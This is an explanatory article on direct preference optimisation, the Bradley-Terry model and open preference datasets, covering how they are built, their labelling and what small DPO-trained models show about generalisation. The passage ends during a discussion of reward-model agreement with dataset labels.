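# Small open preference datasets and DPO-trained models: what they show about preference modelling and generalisation

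## Preference pairs, DPO and what counts as small

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label on the better one. Since then, companies, universities and hobbyists have published comparison datasets and the models they trained on them, often small enough for one or two graphics processors to handle. The leading laboratories keep their preference data private, so much of what outsiders know about preference training comes from open datasets and small models, which anyone can retrain with one component changed.

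A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its probability for a whole response is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in that response. Researchers work with the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum and gives numbers like −42 instead of decimals with eighteen zeros after the point.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers teach the model to answer prompts by collecting good responses and training it to make them more probable. The model learns to imitate these examples, but they do not show it what to avoid. A preference pair adds this information by giving a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For a question about descaling a kettle, the chosen response might give the amount of vinegar and the waiting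 time, while the rejected one recommends reading the manual. The person or model labelling the pair does not need to be able to write the ideal answer. Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### From comparisons to a reward

Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how they come about. The popular choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge's preference between responses A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

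$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The model can represent noisy judges, but not cyclic preferences, where judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so the model does not determine the zero point of the reward, and scores for responses to different prompts are not comparable.

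Before DPO, developers usually used preference pairs to train an explicit reward model. They took the SFT model, added a linear layer that outputs one number for a response, and trained the whole model until chosen responses scored above rejected ones. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed label. Developers then trained the language model with reinforcement learning, commonly using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It requires training several models and sampling constantly from one of them, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable.

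### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO aims at the same optimum without the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the objective that the reinforcement learning step tries to maximise. Write $\pi$ for the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

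The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The right-hand term penalises the model for differing from the reference model. The difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's responses, which is zero when the two models are the same and grows as they diverge. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could end up producing only a handful of high-scoring responses, or text so unlike the training pairs that the reward model's scores are unreliable.

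For a fixed reward the problem has an exact solution. Moving the penalty inside the average, flipping the sign and dividing by beta leaves the task of minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a term that does not depend on $\pi$, this is the divergence between $\pi$ and the following distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

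A divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Even estimating it takes a lot of computation, which had made the formula hard to use.

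Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains contains nothing but probabilities that two language models can supply. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and writing $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, gives the DPO loss:

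$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of a response to the reference model's. The margin is the difference between the two rewards. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, means that one can compute a score for any response from the two models' probabilities, without having trained a model to output scores.

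DPO does not narrow the range of preferences that a model can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, each family of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt contains exactly one reward of the form DPO uses. The proof concerns what a sufficiently flexible model could represent. Only experiments can show which reward an actual network learns from a few thousand pairs, and explicit and implicit rewards learned from the same pairs can diverge on new inputs.

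### One pair, worked through

Take beta as 0.1 and a single pair. The log-probabilities before and after some training are as follows.

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −55 | −5 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. Its sigmoid, about 0.67, is the modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. The loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.40. Before the first training step the two models were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

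The reference model already favoured the chosen response by 8 units of log-probability, but DPO counts only the change from there. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^7$, roughly 1,100, which the small beta scales down to a mild preference, a probability of 0.67. With beta at 0.5, the same change would give a margin of 3.5, a probability of 0.97 and a loss of 0.03, so further training on this pair would gain little. A larger beta therefore holds the model near its reference, because a modest change is enough to make the loss small. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

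The gradient of the loss determines how each training step changes the model's parameters. For one pair, with $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big)$$

A step against this gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $w$ depends on how badly the model orders the pair. It was 0.5 at the start, has fallen to about 0.33 in the example, and would approach 1 for a pair that the model ranks firmly the wrong way round, so training concentrates on the pairs the model misorders. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

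The DPO loss doesn't require the chosen response to become more probable. If its log-probability had fallen from −42 to −44 while the rejected response's fell from −50 to −59, the margin would still be 0.7. Researchers call this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. It also happens in ordinary training runs, such as the one described in the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*. On the evaluation pairs, that model's average margin is 0.66, but its average implicit reward is −0.86 for chosen responses and −1.53 for rejected ones, so on average both became less probable than under the reference model. The model orders 74% of the pairs correctly. Its average loss is 0.55, well above the 0.42 of a single pair with a margin of 0.66, because a pair in the wrong order raises the loss more than a pair in the right order by the same margin lowers it.

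### What counts as small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used the word for a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The term has since shifted to smaller models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) has 3 billion parameters, and its developers compare it with models of 3 to 4 billion. A boundary of about 3 billion is workable, with models of 7 to 8 billion as the usual larger comparison.

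The plainest reason to work at these sizes is that training takes little compute. Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM3 on 384 H100 processors for 24 days, or about 221,000 processor-hours. Preference training on top of a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that. The runs that Tunstall and colleagues describe typically took 2 to 4 hours on 16 A100 processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026) applied DPO to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one or two processors, in no more than two hours per pass through the data. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Lambert also points out, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, that because the reference model never changes, one can compute its log-probabilities once in advance and cut peak memory by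 about half.

Runs that need little compute are also easier to repeat. The outcome of a single run depends on the learning rate, beta and the random seed, so an apparent difference between two datasets can easily be due to the seeds. In their simplest experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained 22 models to compare DPO with other methods across a range of settings, which few groups could do at 70 billion parameters. They used GPT-2-large, which has under 1 billion.

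Developers can also release checkpoints, the saved states of a model at successive points in training. Computing an implicit reward requires the probabilities of both the trained model and its reference, so outsiders can do it exactly only when the developers release the SFT checkpoint along with the final one. Some developers release much more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came with full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used such releases to follow OLMo 2 and Pythia models through pretraining, found the same three phases in both families, and also examined SFT and DPO.

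Five families supply most of the starting models.

| Family | Developer | Sizes that recur in small-scale work | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | up to 2.8 billion | weights, pretraining checkpoints |
| SmolLM | Hugging Face | up to 3 billion | weights, data mixtures, training recipe |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 1 and 7 billion | weights, data, code, logs, checkpoints |
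| Qwen | Alibaba | 0.6 to 4 billion | weights |
| Llama | Meta | 3 and 8 billion | weights, under a restrictive licence |

The last column affects what an experiment can prove. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) warn that undisclosed pretraining data may already contain the questions of a later test, and they cite cases in which reinforcement learning then worked as well with spurious rewards as with true ones. A preference experiment on a Qwen or Llama model carries the same risk, and nobody outside the company that trained the model can rule it out. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* began with a Llama model and added an OLMo model for much the same reason.

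### From DPO to Zephyr, and after

The original DPO experiments were also small. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews with GPT-2-large, on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, and on summaries of forum posts with GPT-J (6 billion parameters). In the film-review task, a sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given drift from the reference model. DPO did best at every level of drift, even against a version of PPO with access to the true reward. On summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO won 61% of comparisons against human-written references and PPO won 57%. The gap is narrow, and GPT-4's judgements changed with the wording of its instructions. Given a simple request to pick the better summary, it favoured longer and more repetitive texts than people did. In a human study, people preferred DPO's summaries to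 PPO's 58% of the time, which gives some support to DPO's lead.

According to Lambert, who co-authored Zephyr and Olmo 3, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open in early 2023, and most supposedly aligned models had received only SFT. Lambert says it took until about the autumn to find data and settings with which DPO worked well.

Zephyr made the recipe popular. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO with beta at 0.1 on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four model responses each, scored by GPT-4. They used no human labels. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times the parameters and was trained with costly human feedback, scored 6.86.

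Tunstall and colleagues also compared training sequences, which is more instructive than the headline result. SFT alone scored 6.64. Adding a second round of SFT on the best-rated UltraFeedback responses lowered the score to 6.19, while adding a round of DPO on the same dataset instead raised it to 7.00. The model therefore gained something from the contrast with rejected responses that it did not gain from imitating the chosen ones. DPO without any SFT scored only 4.76, because the model never learned where its turn in the conversation should end. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge a major limitation of these figures: GPT-4 was the judge, and it is known to favour wordy answers and models distilled from it. GPT-4 had also scored the training responses, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr remained much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics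 and coding, and its training did not address safety.

By 2025 DPO had become a standard component of open training recipes. *SmolLM2* (2025) finished training with DPO on UltraFeedback, after trials of several public datasets. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face switched to anchored preference optimisation, a variant it found more stable. It built preference pairs for the model's reasoning mode with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Ettinger and colleagues placed DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical answer. They report gains at each stage.

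Recipes from 2026 vary more. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) still applies DPO directly after SFT, and its developers released the preference data for both model sizes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts DPO after reinforcement learning. Its 70B model trains first on a fixed set of pairs and then with online DPO, which keeps the prompts but discards the stored responses. The 8B model uses only online DPO at this stage. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) skips DPO and follows SFT with 200 steps of RLVR.

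Lambert suspects that DPO produces solid models but not the best ones, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that could produce better ones. He offers no direct comparison to support this. If he is right, small DPO experiments are most relevant to open training recipes and only indirectly relevant to the most capable systems.

Experiments of this kind can address three questions. The first is what a dataset rewards. The labels are public, so anyone can check whether the chosen responses are more accurate or merely longer. The second is what the model learned from the dataset, which may be less than the data contained or something else entirely. When Rafailov and colleagues moved their summarisers from forum posts to news articles, DPO's win rate dropped to 36%, still ahead of PPO's 26%, and they called for a fuller study. The third is whether either finding carries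 over to larger models, which researchers can test by repeating a run at several sizes. The founding papers left this question open, because Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6 billion parameters and Tunstall and colleagues could only guess that the gains might be greater at 70 billion.

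## Choosing an open preference dataset

DPO trains a model on the differences between the two responses in each pair. If the chosen responses mostly come from a stronger model, or contain comments that the rejected ones lack, the model being trained can learn those differences, regardless of what the labellers intended. So before training on a dataset, it helps to know who wrote the prompts, which models answered them, who judged the answers, and how the judgments were turned into pairs.

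### Human comparisons

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is among the oldest general-purpose datasets still in use. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues hired US crowdworkers to chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. The crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from that response. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response, so a developer who wants a harmless model must treat the other response as the chosen one.

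The collection has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, so there are far fewer independent conversations than comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. They let workers decide what "helpful" meant and did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflict, since reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

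Nvidia's HelpSteer2 is smaller and far more heavily checked. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, took over 95% of their 10,681 prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because their US annotators could not judge them. Each prompt has two responses. Nvidia's own models wrote about 86% of the responses, and the rest came from Mixtral (an open model) and from people. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team and its contractor then discarded about half of all annotations, including those of annotators who often disagreed with the others. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though some of that rise comes from discarding annotations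 that disagreed.

Converting ratings into preference pairs by choosing the higher-rated response misses some of the preferences annotators express when they compare responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides data that show this. Annotators compared responses that had already been rated, using a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs where these were far apart or averaged near zero, which left 7,118 pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A conversion based on helpfulness ratings would have to discard those pairs or order them at random. In the team's early experiments, reward models trained on converted ratings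 did comparatively poorly.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 comparisons and brought back the subjects that HelpSteer2 had excluded. Code makes up 22% of the comparisons, prompts in 13 languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%. Seventeen models wrote the responses. Annotators for the science part needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed work experience in software. The labels also reflect the annotation guidelines. Code annotators had to consider whether a program contained enough comments, so a model trained on these pairs partly learns to prefer better-commented code. Some comparisons average out to a tie and cannot be used as preference pairs.

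### Web votes and AI ratings

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses Reddit users' votes instead of hired annotators' judgements. Researchers at Stanford collected 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 forums, on subjects from baking to law. Early comments get more votes simply because more people see them, so the researchers kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was no older than the other. If a later comment scores higher, readers probably preferred it. Some distortion remains, because voters can see the current score and tend to follow it. According to the dataset's card, the preferred comment is also not necessarily the more factual one.

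UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the dataset behind Zephyr, uses GPT-4 as the judge. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets, and four models picked at random from a pool of 17 answered each one. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that good and bad answers would share writing styles and a model trained on the data could not use style to predict quality. GPT-4 saw the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for each score. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes graded its own answers.

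### From four ratings to one pair

Developers have to convert UltraFeedback's rated responses into pairs before DPO can use them. *Preference Packing* (2026) notes that almost all open preference datasets already come as pairs. An invented example on UltraFeedback's scales shows what this conversion loses. A user asks for an explanation, in at most 50 words, of how to descale a kettle without vinegar.

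| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: citric acid, correct, 40 words | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: citric acid, correct, 200 words | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C: baking soda, which does not work, 30 words | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 |
| D: vinegar, 45 words | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 |

Suppose the developer averages each response's four scores, takes the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and draws the rejected one at random from the other three. Response A is always chosen. The pair shows a preference for keeping to the word limit if the rejected response is B, for getting the chemistry right if it is C, and for reading the question if it is D. The finished pair doesn't record which of these preferences it shows.

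The pairs also omit the size of the gap between scores. A beats B by 0.5 and C by 2.25, but the DPO loss receives only the two texts and their order. HelpSteer2-Preference gives some idea of how much the missing information helps, at least for explicit reward models. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models on the same pairs with and without the annotators' strength of preference, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Giving strong preferences more weight in the loss raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7, but requiring a larger margin for them left it at 91.5.

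Cui and colleagues report a comparable result for the separate criteria. Their reward model predicted human choices in four other datasets with 71.0% accuracy when trained on the four detailed scores and 69.9% when trained on a single overall score. GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave the detailed scores but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores, which may explain the difference.

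The conversion also discards two of the four responses, and keeps only one of the six possible pairs. B against C would have been informative, because it compares a correct answer that ignores the word limit with a false one that obeys it. Discarding five pairs is less wasteful than it would be if they were independent, because pairs from one prompt repeat the same texts. The SHP card warns that models easily overfit when a comment appears in many pairs.

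### Mixtures and single-skill sets

Many developers now start from a mixture of existing datasets. The Tulu 3 preference mix, which Lambert and colleagues assembled for the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 models, combines pairs from more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) count 272,898 pairs in the mix and note that individual pairs lack descriptive metadata, which makes it hard to reuse only part of it. Maxime Labonne's smaller orpo-dpo-mix-40k has 44,218 pairs from several public sources, limited to those whose chosen response had reached a minimum score.

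Vezora's Code-Preference-Pairs has over 55,000 pairs covering a single skill. The chosen response is a working program with explanatory comments, and the rejected one is a version with bugs inserted and no comments to point them out. Because the bugs are deliberate, no judge is needed to decide which program is better. But the comments also differ, so a model can reduce its loss on these pairs just by learning to write comments.

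Developers also adapt existing mixtures. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a family of Hebrew models whose developers took the version of the Tulu 3 mix made for 70B models, removed everything that wasn't in English and sampled 150,000 pairs. Their final set has 260,000 pairs, including some that train the model to answer in the right language after using a tool. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* instead describes building a separate dataset for each of two models, so any comparison of the finished models is also a comparison of their datasets.

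| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Judge and scale | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers | mostly 52B Anthropic models | crowdworkers, better of two | about 162,000 comparisons |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit votes | 385,563 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | six public datasets | 17 models | GPT-4, 1 to 5 on four criteria | 63,967 prompts, four responses each |
| HelpSteer2 | mostly ShareGPT users | mostly Nvidia models | at least three annotators, 0 to 4 on five attributes | 10,681 prompts, two responses each |
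| HelpSteer2-Preference | as HelpSteer2 | as HelpSteer2 | usually three to five annotators, −3 to 3 | 7,118 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | ShareGPT and WildChat users | 17 models | three to five annotators, −3 to 3 | 40,476 comparisons, some tied |
| Tulu 3 mix | several datasets | many open and proprietary models | varies by source | 272,898 pairs |
| orpo-dpo-mix-40k | several datasets | varies by source | varies, with a minimum score for chosen responses | 44,218 pairs |
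| Code-Preference-Pairs | existing code datasets | working code and a version with inserted bugs | none, the construction sets the order | over 55,000 pairs |

### Human or AI labels

The main argument for AI labels is that they are cheaper and easier to collect at scale. Cui and colleagues obtained scores for 255,864 responses without hiring annotators, and argue that human datasets stay small or narrow because human annotation is slow and expensive. AI labels also help predict human preferences to some extent. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the response that humans preferred in 66.7% of comparisons from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. Adding human comparisons to its training data, including some from the same source, raised this to 71.0%.

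Wang and colleagues on the HelpSteer3 team argue for human labels over GPT-4's. They say that GPT-4's own accuracy, which they put at 86.0% on RewardBench, limits any dataset it labels. They also mention that GPT-4 is biased towards its own output and that of models that imitate it, and that OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of GPT-4's output, whereas Nvidia released the HelpSteer data under a permissive licence. They add that the leading laboratories still pay human specialists to label data although they have the strongest models. The 86.0% figure is weaker support than it appears, because the same paper criticises RewardBench for flaws in its test pairs, some of which GPT-4 labelled.

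The measured results don't settle whether human or AI labels are better. In the HelpSteer2 comparison, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human ratings scored 88.8 on RewardBench, while ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters and training data partly generated by GPT-4, scored 90.8. RewardBench also relies partly on GPT-4, which may have helped ArmoRM. For DPO, Djuhera and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which synthetic datasets beat human-annotated ones. But many human datasets of that period had loosely checked labels and responses from weak models, so such a comparison is weak evidence about what careful human labelling can do. On present evidence, AI labels are a sensible default for general chat. Human labels seem most worth their cost where the judge would need expertise that the available models lack, or where the research question is about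 people's preferences.

### Whose preferences

Human preference labels depend on who gives them. At one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the HH-RLHF data. HelpSteer2 relied on about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States, and Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Its procedure still discards any comparison on which even the three closest judgments are far apart, treating it as too subjective or carelessly judged. This is reasonable for factual questions, but on contested moral or political questions it would remove the cases in which groups of people want different things.

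Training adds to the problem because the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward. A model trained on pooled labels therefore learns something like the majority's preference, or very little where opposing groups are of equal size. A researcher can study this only if the dataset records who gave each label. *MixDPO* (2026), which tests a variant of DPO that allows the strength of preferences to vary, uses two such datasets. PRISM includes demographic details and value profiles for over 1,500 annotators, and some of its conversations are deliberately about values or controversial subjects. Community Alignment collects preferences in several languages and cultural settings. HH-RLHF has no demographic information, so *MixDPO* treats it as a relatively uniform control. This is practical for the experiment, but the missing information does not show that the annotators agreed.

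Annotators hired by different companies may use the same preference scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators labelled the general, science and code parts, and mostly judged one response clearly better. Annotators from Translated, a translation company, labelled the multilingual part, and their judgments cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Until someone tests which explanation is right, it isn't safe to assume that a "2" means the same thing in every part.

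### Broad or narrow coverage

Training on a narrow dataset can improve the skill it targets and damage others. Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO with identical settings on several datasets, starting from an SFT-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Code-Preference-Pairs raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 57.9% to 70.7%. HumanEval scores programs by running them, so a habit of adding comments can't explain the whole gain. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0% to 45.1%. The Tulu 3 mix raised the code score less, to 67.2%, but also raised the science score, to 57.9%.

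A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, gained as much on HumanEval from the same code pairs and lost nothing on ARC-Challenge. The broad mix is still the safer choice for a general assistant. A narrow set is useful for research because an experimenter who knows how the two responses in each pair differ can test whether the model learned that difference or something correlated with it.

### Many pairs or few careful ones

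More pairs usually help, with diminishing returns. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling added a similar amount. That finding applies to adding more data of the same kind, and differences in quality can outweigh differences in size. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four human-labelled datasets. It scored 88.8 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, and 73.9 when trained on HH-RLHF, which has more than ten times as many. Careful labelling explains only part of this gap. HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger models, and its reward model learned to predict five ratings, which contain more information than a choice between two responses.

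The advantage did not carry over to DPO. When Djuhera and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, its average score over 14 benchmarks rose only from 50.1 to 50.4, while training on the Tulu 3 mix raised it to 54.0. They had built the HelpSteer2 pairs from average ratings, a method that had already worked badly for Nvidia. The benchmarks also test knowledge, mathematics and code more than the helpfulness that HelpSteer2's annotators rated. The result is therefore weak evidence against small, careful datasets in general, but it does show that a dataset's results with explicit reward models are a poor guide to how much it will improve a model trained with DPO.

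In an early, small-scale experiment, *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (Bernardelle and Demartini, 2024) varied the number of preference pairs used for DPO. Bernardelle and Demartini pooled three public datasets: about 7,600 multi-turn conversations (Capybara), 12,900 pairs of responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Orca), and 63,600 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the 67,248 training pairs, using three random seeds for each amount, and a judge compared each trained model with the starting model on MT-Bench. Performance tended to improve with more data, but it dipped at 60% and then recovered, and one of the three seeds followed a different path. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a few changed verdicts could produce such a dip.

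Averaged over the five fractions, the model's wins exceeded its losses by 15.4 percentage points with the pooled data and by 7.6 points with UltraFeedback alone. UltraFeedback supplies three quarters of the pool, so the pooled data produced twice the gain with only about a third more pairs. The pool's variety is a likelier cause than its size, although the benchmark is too small for the exact ratio between the gains to be reliable.

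Later work has focused on which pairs to keep. Djuhera and colleagues selected 190,000 pairs from five datasets, using automatic ratings of prompts and responses. Both the Llama and the Qwen model scored about two points higher on average with this set than with the larger Tulu 3 mix. A first selection of 170,000 pairs gave the Llama model an average of 54.2. Adding 17,000 pairs in mathematics and code raised that to 55.4, and 3,000 more in general information-seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.0. The last gain is small enough for the random seed to matter. The Tulu mix has roughly 100,000 more pairs than the first selection, but adding 20,000 targeted pairs evidently helped more than that extra size did.

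Researchers agree less on whether to prefer pairs with a large score gap. The Stanford researchers trained a reward model on cooking questions from SHP, using only pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score and at most five pairs from each post. Accuracy improved on test pairs with small and moderate gaps and did not fall on the rest. Djuhera and colleagues kept the HelpSteer3 pairs to which a reward model gave the largest gaps, and the average benchmark score after DPO fell by about 1% for Llama and 0.7% for Qwen. Both findings can be right, because the Stanford test used gaps in votes and measured how well a model ranks comments, while the HelpSteer3 test used gaps in a reward model's scores and measured what a model writes after training.

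## Checking the labels before training

Without training a model, a developer can partly find out how many of a dataset's labels are wrong and what the chosen responses have in common besides being better. Knowing who labelled the dataset does not answer either question. Djuhera and colleagues ran checks of this kind on the five datasets in their benchmark comparison: the Tulu 3 mix, orpo-dpo-mix-40k, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs.

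They annotated every pair with Magpie, a framework in which a language model labels training examples. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters put each prompt in one of 12 task categories. It also rated the prompt's difficulty, from very easy to very hard, and its quality (how clear and specific it is), from very poor to excellent. FsfairX, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, then scored both responses. If the rejected response got the higher score, they counted the pair as misordered.

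The prompts are fairly similar across the four general datasets. Requests for information are the largest category in each, ranging from about 38% of orpo-dpo-mix-40k to 51% of HelpSteer2. The share of mathematics varies more, from 29% of orpo-dpo-mix-40k to under 4% of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The 70B model rated more than three quarters of the prompts good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2. There it rated 35% of the prompts average or worse, often because they lacked context.

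Djuhera and colleagues also found that chosen responses to better prompts get higher rewards, and they take this as evidence that poor prompts weaken preference training. The evidence is weak because rejected responses to better prompts get higher rewards too, and DPO learns only from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Also, FsfairX is a Bradley-Terry model, so its scores for different prompts are not comparable.

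### What 70 to 80% agreement means

FsfairX's ranking matched the stated order in only 70 to 80% of pairs in the four general datasets, and more often in Code-Preference-Pairs. A mismatch may mean that the label is wrong, that the two responses are about equally good, or that FsfairX's ranking is wrong, so the results don't show that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the labels are right in a share $p$ of pairs, the reward model is right in a share $q$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

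$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels and is always right, 25% of the labels are wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, about 19% are wrong, and if it is right 80% of the time, about 8% are. A reward model that is right 75% of the time would produce the same agreement with no wrong labels.

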